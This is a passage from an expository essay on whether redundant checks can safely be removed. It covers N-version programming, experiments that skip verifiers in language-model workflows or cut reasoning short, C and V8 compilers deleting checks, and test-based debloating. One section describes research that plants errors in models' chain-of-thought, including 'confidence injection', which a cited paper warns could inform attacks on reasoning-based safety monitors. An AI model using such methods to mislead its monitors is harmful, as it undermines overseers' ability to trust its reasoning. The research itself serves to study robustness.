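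### The critics and the reply

The main supporters of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), were Algirdas Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the students in the experiment had worked without a rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiment had come out differently. Six teams had each used a different programming language, and only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that the researchers removed before acceptance.

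Knight and Leveson answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 cases, and the programs failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. The task was small, but so was the one at UCLA. Most importantly, counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. Kelly himself took part in a later experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. That experiment also found that failures were not independent.

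Joseph raised another objection, which applies to checks as well as programs. If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, comparing the answers will reveal an error. Knight and Leveson reply that a system also fails if it produces no answer when it needs one. That is right for an interceptor but less so for an invoice, where a disagreement can put the payment on hold. Swedish railways used two programs in this way, and signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The objection makes little difference to the experiment, though, because voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome.

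On independence, Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. The critics may still be right that a better development method would reduce shared failures, but showing this would require an experiment that compares methods on the same task. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the task they had used.

### Why separate work can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written in complete isolation could fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

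(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which rarely happens. If some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose that one error in fifty is hard to catch, and that two checks each miss half of the hard errors and none of the rest. Each check then misses 1 per cent of all errors. If their misses among the hard errors are independent, a quarter of the hard errors get past both checks, or 0.5 per cent of all errors. That is fifty times the 0.01 per cent we would expect if their misses were independent across all errors, even though the two checks share no data or code.

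Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect majority voting. They assumed that a program fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and that a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Under these assumptions, the system needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. If some inputs make more than half of all programs fail, adding programs can even make the majority answer worse. Adding an invoice check, by contrast, can't let more errors through, because any one check can hold a payment, though it can produce more false alarms.

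*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

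A company that wants a useful backup should look for a check that tends to miss different errors from the first. For example, phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract doesn't depend on the supplier record. If the first check misses 1 per cent of errors and the call misses 10 per cent, the two together miss 0.1 per cent, as long as their misses are independent. If the backup is instead a second query to the same record, which also misses 1 per cent but shares half of its misses with the first, the two together miss 0.5 per cent. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a different method can be so much less reliable that two versions built separately by the better method would make a safer pair.

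The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program, and that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Programs from one model may share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because they all come from the same training, or differences in prompts and random variation may make their mistakes more varied. Researchers can test this with the 1986 method, by counting how often the programs fail together and comparing that with the number expected from their separate failure rates if they failed independently.

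### Demonstrating and forecasting very rare failures

If independence can't be assumed, showing that a whole system has a low failure rate requires testing the whole system, and for very low rates this takes too long. Butler and Finelli considered an aviation requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

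They also examined whether developers could forecast the failure rate from how it falls as they remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in that experiment, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These forecasts also assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

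Progress is slow partly because a program can contain many faults that each rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. An invoice check may have to catch a similar collection of rare mistakes. If a hundred kinds of mistake each occur once in a million invoices, together they affect one invoice in 10,000, but few developers would write a test case for any one of them.

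Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers do not usually rigorously demonstrate the reliability of software in the most critical roles. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety level, while accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

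Invoices are an easier case than aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow that testing may show that a system meets even a very strict target if the system receives inputs slowly in use but developers can test it quickly. In the example above, the company needs to know only whether problems reach the second check on more than 13 invoices in a million. If each test takes a few seconds, 230,000 tests are feasible. Finding 230,000 invoices that have known correct outcomes and resemble next year's is harder.

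Repeating a test can provide more information because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. An agent that handled an invoice correctly once may still get it wrong one time in twenty. An evaluator could run each of the 1,000 test invoices 100 times to find those on which the agent is least reliable, and could try to extrapolate from them to the worst cases among a million invoices. But these 100,000 runs are less informative than 100,000 independent invoices would be, because they cover only the situations in the test set. If no supplier in the test set changed banks while an invoice was waiting, repeating the runs will not show how the agent handles such a change.

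## Experiments that remove verification from language-model workflows

The most direct way to measure what a check contributes is to run the same cases with and without it. Researchers have done this with workflows that use one language-model call to review the output of others, and with single models that recheck their own answers. Removing the review usually saves a lot of computation and changes few results. Whether a company should find this reassuring depends on why so few results change.

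### One component removed at a time

Xu and colleagues built a workflow from five calls to the same language model. A planner outlines a solution, two executors each produce an answer, a verifier checks their work and can rewrite it, and a summariser writes the final answer. For each task, the researchers ran the full workflow and then reran it with one component missing, keeping the prompts, settings and marking the same. Without the verifier, the summariser works directly from the executors' answers. Without the summariser, the verifier's answer is final. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,100 tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with six runs per task. The researchers then repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B, a similar-sized model from another company.

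In these experiments, a skip counts as safe on a task if the workflow scores at least as well without the component as with it. So if the full workflow gets a task wrong, every skip on that task counts as safe.

Xu and colleagues also prove that logs of full runs alone are not enough to determine which skips are safe. Any set of such logs that contains some successes could come from a world where skipping the verifier never changes a score or from one where skipping it turns some of those successes into failures.

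The proof assumes nothing about how the verifier affects the final answer. Someone who knows how the steps connect can sometimes infer from the logs what would have happened without a check. In the invoice procedure, if the second check passes an invoice and no later step uses the result, the agent would have paid that invoice without the check too. But the logs don't show what would happen without the first check, because the invoices it diverted never reached the second. In a workflow of language models, the summariser reads whatever the verifier writes, so even an approval could change the final answer. Paired runs show what happens without the verifier on the tasks that researchers try, but researchers still have to predict the result for any other task.

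### Two sets of a hundred programming tasks

The programming tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with automatic tests. On one set of 100 tasks, skipping the verifier every time raised the pass rate from 69 to 70 per cent, and no task went from right to wrong. On the next 100, skipping it lowered the pass rate from 63 to 61 per cent. In both tasks that went from right to wrong, the two executors had written the same wrong code and the verifier had repaired it.

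A developer might try to avoid such losses by skipping the verifier only when the executors agree. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that skips it when the two programs have the same structure, ignoring details such as layout. They also tested a rule that skips it only when both programs pass the tests visible to the workflow:

| When to skip the verifier | First set: skipped | First set: lost | Second set: skipped | Second set: lost |
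|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Both programs have the same structure | 93 | 0 | 94 | 2 |
| Both programs pass the visible tests | 69 | 0 | 58 | 0 |

The rule based on structure produced no losses in 93 skips on the first set, but that result did not exclude the 2.1 per cent loss rate seen on the second. By the rule of three, 93 skips without a loss put the upper bound on the loss rate at about 3.2 per cent. If the true rate had been 2.1 per cent, 93 skips would still have produced no losses about 14 per cent of the time.

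Xu and colleagues present the two sets as a test of how well skipping works when the tasks come from a different source. Both losses were in the second set, but two losses are too few to show that it was different in kind. If the losses had been distributed at random among the 187 skips, both would have been in the second set about a quarter of the time.

The same results show that agreement between executors is weak evidence that a program is correct. In the second set, the executors produced 94 pairs of programs with matching structure, but only 58 of those pairs passed the tests. The verifier changed the outcome for only two of the 36 that failed. Most of the remaining 34 count as safe skips because the full workflow also failed on them.

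So a small loss from skipping a check can mean that there are few errors to catch, or that the check is bad at catching them. Here, errors were common and the verifier was weak. A company that found the same pattern in its payments could save money by dropping the check, but it would have a stronger reason to replace it with one that reliably catches errors.

### Guards and calibration

Xu and colleagues used the paired runs to train a controller that decides what to skip for each task. For each kind of skip, a simple statistical classifier uses the task and the output so far to estimate the probability that the skip is safe. The controller accepts the skip if this probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set using separate calibration tasks. A threshold is eligible only if no skip it allows lowers a calibration task's score, average accuracy does not fall, and an upper confidence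 bound on the loss rate is at most 15 per cent. They use the eligible threshold that saves the most.

These conditions are lenient. The bound has a confidence level of only 80 per cent, and by its formula five calibration tasks without a loss would meet the limit. The paper lists larger calibration groups, of 50 to 150 tasks, but even 50 tasks without a loss leave a 95 per cent upper bound of 6 per cent on the loss rate. For one set of school mathematics problems, the chosen threshold was zero, so the classifier accepted every skip.

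The controller therefore relies heavily on its guards, fixed conditions that the classifier cannot override. In mathematics, the executors must reach the same number, and in programming, both programs must pass the visible tests. If the guard prevents the controller from skipping the verifier, the workflow runs the verifier and may then skip the summariser instead. On the second set of programming tasks, the controller skipped the verifier 57 times and the summariser 43 times. The pass rate stayed at 63 per cent, and no task went from passing to failing.

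Xu and colleagues say that this saved 31.2 per cent of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The programming guard alone saved 12.89 per cent, and skipping the summariser on all 100 tasks saved 17.0 per cent, which together come to only 29.89 per cent.

The programming guard may also have had an advantage that few real systems have. The verifier's program passed the visible tests on 69 tasks in one set and 63 in the other, and these numbers equal the full workflow's scores. This suggests, though Xu and colleagues do not say so, that the guard used the same tests that marked the final answers. If so, it could hardly have caused a task to fail, because it skipped the verifier only when both programs had already passed those tests. The equivalent for invoices would be a reliable list of every supplier's true account number,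 and a company with such a list would not need two checks against a less reliable record.

Multiple-choice questions have no such test. On 100 questions from the benchmark MMLU, the controller skipped the verifier every time. One question that the full workflow had answered correctly came out wrong; it was about virus pandemics, and both executors chose the same wrong option. Accuracy stayed at 73 per cent because another answer changed from wrong to right. With Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, always skipping the verifier raised accuracy on MMLU from 82 to 83 per cent, but three answers that were correct in the full workflow became wrong.

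Skipping verification can improve results because a verifier sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On 250 mathematics problems, the controller raised accuracy from 65.2 to 66.4 per cent, a gain of three problems with none lost. This is a fair argument against running every check on every case. But average accuracy gives gains and losses equal weight. In the invoice example, avoiding a false alarm saves €10 and missing a bad payment costs €20,000, so the company would need to count gains and losses separately.

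The researchers also asked the model, in a prompt, whether the next component could be left out. This lost one or two tasks in each of the twelve combinations of model and task set, while the controller lost one task in total across all twelve. The model's own opinion that a check was unnecessary was therefore a worse guide than a record of what happened when the check was missing.

Xu and colleagues state that each confidence bound in their calibration applies to one threshold, not to a search over many, and that none of the bounds holds if the tasks change. A company's tasks will change, so after it began skipping checks, it would have to keep running some cases both with and without them.

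### Models that go back over their own answers

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and often continue after reaching a result, trying another method or going through the steps again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this extra reasoning changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each place where a possible answer appeared. People reviewed 426 of these marks and judged 94 per cent correct.

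The researchers call the reasoning between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

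The share of corrective reflections is low partly because most first answers were already right. The models also reflected more on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Judging how well reflection catches errors requires looking at the cases where the first answer was wrong.

On Math500, the easiest of the five sets, further reasoning raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 92.2 to 97.4 per cent, eliminating two-thirds of its wrong answers. Another model, Magistral, gained 8.6 points on the harder Olympiad Bench. But reflection sometimes lowered accuracy, as when one model fell from 92.8 to 90.7 per cent on problems from the AMC, an American school competition.

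Reflection also helped in training, even when it changed no answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on correct worked solutions, cut off at points ranging from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth. With the same total amount of text, the models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that longer solutions show a model more ways of approaching a problem. A developer who removed reflection from training data because it only repeats the answer would lose this benefit.

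### Stopping at the first answer

If reflections mostly confirm an answer the model already has, a system could stop once it has one. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to detect when an answer appears and another to predict whether a problem needs more thought. Qwen3-8B then stopped at its first answer on problems the second model judged straightforward, and at its third on the rest. It used 24.5 per cent fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 84.7 to 81.8. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points on the AIME 2025 competition problems. On Math500 it fell by only 1.4 points, but wrong answers rose from 2.6 to 4.0 per cent, an increase of about half.

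Other researchers have found similar amounts of apparently wasted reasoning. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, report that five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, asked models for an answer after every step and found that, in solutions that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared on average a third of the way through. Most verification steps came later. But the researchers identified the first right answer by comparing each answer with the correct one. A model in use has no answer key, so it can't tell whether the answer it has reached is right.

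Two groups tried to make models check less. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing words such as "wait", "check" and "verify". In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that falls as they use more such words.

| Study | Method | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
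| Kang and colleagues | Stop at the first or third answer | 24.5% | −2.9 points |
| Min and colleagues | Stop when steps repeat and the answer is stable | 26.2% | Slight gain on average |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | Stop when the model turns to verification | 20–50% | Small on standard sets, larger losses on harder ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Ban words that introduce a second look | 13–60% on mathematics and images | From +6.00 to −7.25 points |
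| Yu and colleagues | Penalise such words, and length, in training | 35.0% and 53.1% (two models) | +2.7 and +5.8 points |

The averages need some care because Min and colleagues give each benchmark equal weight when they average accuracy, but weight token savings by benchmark size. For one model, a gain of 6.7 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, more than offset a loss of 2.7 points on Olympiad Bench, which had 675 problems in the version that Kang and colleagues used.

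Min and colleagues also tested a rule that stops reasoning as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. It cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7 to 23.2 per cent. Two answers drawn from the same unfinished reasoning can agree because the model has made no progress between them. Agreement is weak evidence when both answers have the same source, as with the two executors' identical programs.

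### What clean problems leave out

In all these experiments, the problem statement is correct, nobody tries to deceive the model, and no tool returns false data, so a check can catch only the model's own errors. The results therefore cover one kind of upstream error, such as an executor's faulty program. They don't measure protection against a fraudster who edits a payment order or a database that returns an empty reply, which are among the reasons for the second invoice check.

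The omission matters most when developers train a model to check less. The reward that Yu and colleagues used is zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct answer it falls as the model reflects more and writes more. If a certain kind of fault never occurs in training, looking for it can only lower the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to keep looking, however valuable that would be later.

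Defenders of early stopping can argue that if a second look seldom corrects a model's own mistakes, it is unlikely to do better against a corrupted tool or an attacker. *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in long reasoning, offers some support. It tested Qwen3-8B by inserting a warning that something was wrong. In solutions after the first, the model corrected the error less often than it either ignored the warning or made a superficial edit and continued with the faulty logic.

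Other experiments insert a bad step into a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare its accuracy with that of an undisturbed run. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes this design. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used it on a large scale with nine models. They took problems that every model had solved, including 600 in mathematics, and interfered at five points in each solution. Among other things, they added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia. They then had the model finish each disturbed solution eight times and counted it as robust if most of the answers were right. In most conditions the models were robust on nearly every problem, though smaller models and models disturbed early in their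 reasoning did worse.

So models can often recover from faults that never occur in clean benchmark runs. Some faults take much more reasoning to recover from than others, and some disturbances more than tripled the length of the reasoning. A length limit that seems ample on clean problems could therefore cut a model off while it is correcting an error.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors propagated in 36.8 per cent of cases under a more damaging type of insertion, called confidence injection. The paper warns that such methods could inform attacks on safety systems that rely on written reasoning.

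Planted errors may also be easier to correct than natural ones. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into school mathematics problems. Three DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases even though their written reasoning still ended in a wrong result. Without planted errors, the smallest model's reasoning reached a wrong result on 17.5 per cent of problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Planted errors usually occur in problems the model could have solved, whereas its own errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. An evaluator who tests a check only with simple planted errors will probably overestimate how well it works.

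The silent corrections give some support to early stopping, since these models recovered without noting an error. But an auditor would find the error in the record and no sign that anything had caught it.

Training can also make recovery more likely. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), researchers gave models the start of a solution that contained an error. A model trained to verify its own work recovered more often than the original model or one trained only to produce solutions. Yu and colleagues reported higher accuracy after training models to reflect less, but only on clean mathematics problems. The two findings are compatible, because a model could become better at ordinary problems and worse at noticing an error at the start of a solution.

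Von Recum and colleagues found that short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", are central to recovering from errors. When they paraphrased a model's reasoning in a way that removed such phrases, accuracy fell even though they had added no error. Wang and colleagues banned much the same words but tested the ban on problems without planted errors, while von Recum and colleagues planted errors in models that were free to express doubt. Imposing the ban on models with planted errors would show how much it reduces their ability to recover.

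## Experiments on programs and networks trimmed to what the tests use

Software tools were removing apparently useless steps long before anyone gave procedures to language models. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, deletes a check if it can prove that the check never changes the result. A debloating tool, which shrinks a program to the features somebody needs, may delete a check because no test triggered it. A proof covers far more cases than a set of tests, but it holds only if its premises are true, and some checks exist in case those premises are false.

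### What a compiler may delete

If a language defines the result of every operation, a compiler may replace one piece of code with another only if the program gives the same result on every input. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes a weaker rule for C, a language widely used for operating systems. C leaves some operations undefined, including division by zero, signed integer overflow, and reading memory through a null pointer (one that points to no object). If the original program performs an undefined operation on some input, the new version may do anything on that input.

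This freedom makes programs faster. Processors handle some of these operations differently. For example, shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM chips and 1 on x86 chips. Getting the same result on both would take extra instructions, so the C standard makes programmers responsible for avoiding the operation.

A C compiler may assume that no undefined operation happens, and delete any check that would matter only if one did. Suppose a program is about to write len bytes into a block of memory starting at address buf. If len is enormous, buf + len can wrap round to a small number and pass the test that the write ends within the block. Some programmers guard against this by testing whether buf + len is less than buf. But C leaves pointer overflow undefined, so the compiler gcc assumes that the sum never wraps and deletes the test. Wang and colleagues found similar tests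 in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

### The Linux TUN flaw

In 2009 the same rule turned a minor bug in the Linux kernel into a security hole. The code was in the TUN driver, which lets ordinary programs handle network traffic. One function used a pointer called tun in three steps:

1. It read a value from the object that tun pointed to.
2. If tun was null, it stopped and returned an error.
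3. Otherwise it carried on, and later wrote to an address based on tun.

The programmer had put the read before the check, but the code as written still had two protections. The kernel normally blocks access to page zero, the region of memory that a null pointer refers to, so reading through a null pointer would crash the process. If an attacker had made page zero accessible, the read would succeed, but the check would then detect the null pointer and stop. When gcc compiled the function, it treated the read as proof that tun was not null and deleted the check. An attacker who could make page zero accessible could then get past both protections.

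The deletion follows the C standard. In every run that the standard defines, tun is not null by the time the check runs, so the check changes nothing. But this holds only if the programmer has made no mistake, and there was one in the line before the check. An invoice agent could similarly drop its second check because only invoices with correct bank details are supposed to reach the payment stage. The company added that check to catch invoices that reach the stage with the wrong details.

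Developers first encountered the bug as an ordinary crash. In a mailing-list reply of 6 July, Miller (2009) quoted a patch for a null-pointer error that an earlier change had introduced. Ten days later, Brad Spengler disclosed how to exploit it. According to *Null pointers, one month later* (Corbet, 2009), few people were running the affected version. CIRCL's vulnerability record, *CVE-2009-1897*, lists kernels 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected, but only when built without a gcc option that preserves null-pointer checks.

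### How often the assumption removes a check

Wang and colleagues built a tool called Stack to find other code at risk. Stack simplifies a program twice, first without assuming that undefined operations never happen and then with that assumption, and reports code that becomes removable only the second time. Between July 2012 and March 2013, developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that Stack had found, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. Stack also flagged such code in 3,471 (40 per cent) of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++, though flagged code is not necessarily a security hole.

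The researchers examined all 68 reports for the Postgres database by hand:

| Reports | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 9 | The developers fixed these after seeing how to crash the server |
| 29 | At least one existing compiler already deleted the check |
| 26 | No compiler they tried deleted the check, but a later one might |
| 4 | The check really was redundant |

So only 4 of the 68 were harmless to remove. One of the four was a null check in a Linux kernel function whose caller had already made sure the pointer was not null. Developers often chose to delete such checks or turn them into assertions, which state what the programmer believes must be true.

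Passing today's tests gives little assurance about the 26. Wang and colleagues compiled six sample checks with successive versions of gcc. The 2001 version deleted one of them, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five. A check whose source code has not changed for years can stop having any effect after a compiler upgrade.

Another Postgres bug shows how a test can miss a fault when it runs in the wrong environment. The database checked for overflow only after doing a division that could overflow. In 2006 its developers tried the worst case and decided the result "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe the developers used a 32-bit machine, where a library function returned a harmless number. On 64-bit x86 machines, the division makes the processor stop the program, so a single query could crash the server.

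Compiler writers reply that the standard permits these deletions and that programmers should correct their code. They also point out that removing needless checks is important for speed. Both sides accept that the two versions agree on all defined inputs, but they disagree about whether the comparison should include other inputs. It seems wrong to exclude every run that contains a programming error when judging a check meant to catch such errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that a compiler could warn before such a deletion, or replace an overflow test with a faster one that uses the processor's overflow flag.

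### Bounds checks in V8

A JavaScript compiler can't assume in this way that the programmer made no mistakes, but its proofs can still be wrong. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, has an optimising compiler called TurboFan. TurboFan's type analysis, or typer, works out the range of values each variable can take. If an index is at most 9 and the array has at least 10 elements, a check that the index falls inside the array can never fail. TurboFan used to delete such checks.

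The weak point is the type analysis. Suppose a bug makes it report a maximum of 9 for an index that can reach 1,000. With the bounds check removed, the program can read or overwrite memory beyond the array. Attackers can look for such bugs because a web page supplies the JavaScript that the browser runs.

In February 2019, V8's engineers stopped deleting these checks. *Introduce aborting bounds checks* keeps each check and crashes the program if the check fails. A later change, *Harden type-based elimination of MaybeGrowFastElements*, applies to a step that enlarges an array when a new element would not fit. TurboFan had skipped this step whenever the analysis showed that there was already room. It still skips the step but now inserts an aborting check in case the analysis is wrong. The engineers accepted losing some optimisations and planned to see whether the difference was noticeable.

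According to a comment elsewhere in V8's code, one extra check is there partly to break a known method of exploiting such errors. That comment replaced one stating that the index was known to be in range. Tebbi (2023), in *add more typer hardening*, filed further changes under the same bug number as the 2019 change.

These checks guard against an earlier error in the compiler. If the type analysis is correct, they never fire, so even unlimited test programs would show no benefit from them. Crashing is presumably safer than carrying on, because a failed check means the compiler's analysis was wrong and nobody knows what else is wrong. Likewise, an invoice agent that finds a mismatch it had considered impossible has good reason to hold the payment and call a person rather than just repeat the lookup.

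### Skipping work with a way back

Some compilers skip checks based on observation alone, which is safe because they can undo the decision. A just-in-time compiler, which works while a program is running, records which code runs often and what values turn up, then produces a faster version that assumes the pattern will continue. If the assumption fails, the system returns to slower code that doesn't depend on it, a process called deoptimisation.

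*Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (Yi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how HotSpot, a runtime system for Java, omits a null check from the fast version of the code if the check has run many times without finding a null pointer, even though nothing proves that the next pointer will be valid. If the program then uses a null pointer, the operating system sends HotSpot a signal, and HotSpot returns to a safe state. gcc deleted the same kind of check from the TUN driver, but HotSpot is designed to rely on memory protection in place of the check and to recover when a null pointer triggers it. In the TUN case, an attacker could disable the memory protection, and there was no other safeguard.

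Other assumptions need an explicit guard. In JavaScript, the + sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text. If a function has added small integers 100,000 times, V8 produces a fast version that handles only small integers and first checks that both values are of that type. If the program later passes it "Hello " and "world", the check fails. According to V8's documentation, the engine then reads the current state of the fast code, rebuilds the state that the slow code would have had at the same point, and continues from there. V8 also invalidates fast code that relied on a function's old definition when another part of the program redefines that function.

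Yi and colleagues give a condition for when such speculation saves time. Let p be the probability that the assumption holds, G the time saved when it does, and D the time lost by going back when it doesn't. On average, speculation pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × D.

If going back to the slow code loses 1,000 times as much time as the shortcut saves, the assumption must hold at least 99.9 per cent of the time. This calculation only needs to count time because the slow code still gives the right answer. Without a guard, D must also include the harm from a wrong answer, as in the earlier comparison of the second check's cost with the losses it prevents.

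Being able to return to the slow code can also make the fast code faster. V8's *Speculative Optimizations for WebAssembly using Deopts and Inlining* reports an experiment with a program that makes 200 million calls to a function chosen at run time. The program initially took about 675 milliseconds. V8 then copied the expected function into the fast code, with a test that it was the right one. The running time fell to 180 milliseconds when the fast code also had to contain instructions for handling any other function, and to 90 milliseconds when it could return to the slow code instead. On larger programs the gains were between 1 and 8 per cent.

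The invoice agent could do something similar. At the first check, it would store the account number, the version of the supplier record and the database's reply. Before payment, it would skip the full second check only if the payment order and the record were unchanged and the database had actually returned a match. This guard would catch a change of bank, an altered payment order and a database outage during the first check. Like the full second check, it would miss a record that was false from the start. The guard also has to run before the money leaves, because the agent, like V8's deoptimiser, can't undo actions already taken.

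A developer needs to know which assumptions each shortcut relies on. In *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*, Flückiger and Scherer (2017) proved that several standard optimisations remain correct when combined with speculation. They found the reasoning surprisingly easy once the program's internal representation included explicit assumptions.

### Programs cut down to their tests

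Debloating tools that rely on tests have no such way to restore what they remove. Users who want a smaller program, with fewer features for an attacker to exploit, give the tool examples of the features they need. The tool then deletes code as long as the program gives the same outputs on those examples. It therefore deletes code that is redundant on the test distribution, in the same sense that a check can be.

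*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced Chisel, a tool that repeatedly tries deleting parts of a program and learns which deletions are likely to work. Its output is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining statement would break the specification. If the specification is a set of tests, the output can't contain a removable check that never fires, because deleting it would break nothing. For the same reason, it can't contain two checks that each catch everything the other does. Chisel's website calls the result robust because it is correct with respect to the given specification, but tests don't specify what should happen on inputs they don't cover.

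In *RAZOR*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to allow for untested inputs. Their tool records which instructions run during the tests, then uses rules of thumb to keep related code that did not run. Qian and colleagues said the tool produced working programs and introduced no new security issues.

Later evaluations were less favourable to such tools. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten of them on 20 programs, and only 13 per cent of the attempts produced a sound and robust program. *Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality* reports four program crashes each for Chisel and Razor, though it also promotes a rival tool.

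In *Studying and Improving the Soundness of Input-Based Feature-Oriented Debloating*, Yuan, Leng and colleagues applied seven debloating techniques, including Chisel and Razor, to 18 programs. They then searched for crashes with fuzzers, which generate large numbers of unusual inputs, and counted a crash only if the original program did not have the same problem. The techniques removed 37 to 71 per cent of the lines of code and introduced between 49 and 93 new faults. About 35 of these appeared on inputs that used features the tools were supposed to preserve. A major cause was that the tools had deleted checks for invalid cases, such as null pointers, that none of the example inputs had triggered.

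Some of the damage from trimming doesn't cause a crash. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of eight tools with versions of 11 programs trimmed by hand. Two researchers trimmed each program independently and agreed closely. They kept only 37 per cent of the lines in the sorting program, so most of its code was unnecessary for the chosen use. But tools that relied on running tests removed up to 94 per cent of the code that should have stayed.

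The losses included error handling, which is hard to trigger in a test, and code that stops two threads of a program from changing the same data at once. Without such protection, a program may pass every test and then fail under heavy use. Bilal and colleagues therefore doubt the common view that better test cases would solve the problem. Their standard arguably depends on a judgement about which error handling is worth keeping, but the crashes that Yuan and colleagues found do not, and they support the same conclusion.

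Tools based on proof had the opposite problem. They usually preserved correct behaviour, but often kept code from every function the researchers considered unnecessary. A company that let its agent skip only the checks it could prove useless might also save very little.

Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise called BlockAug. When a check never finds a problem in testing, the program still evaluates its condition each time; only the code for handling a failure goes unused. BlockAug replaces that unused code with an instruction to print a message and exit. This removed more than 98 per cent of the faults and made the trimmed programs about 6 per cent larger. The programs' ability to handle new inputs for the features they were meant to keep fell by about 6 per cent. For invoices, the equivalent would be to keep the comparison of account numbers, remove the agent's instructions for resolving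 a mismatch, and send every mismatch to a person.

### Networks with parts removed

Developers also prune neural networks by setting many of their weights to zero, which can save memory and computation with little loss of average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers to find images on which the groups' most common answers differed. Overall accuracy was similar, but the damage was concentrated on a small set of images, which were more often unusual or hard to classify. Some of the weights that seemed dispensable on average therefore mattered for rare cases, as an unused error handler can.

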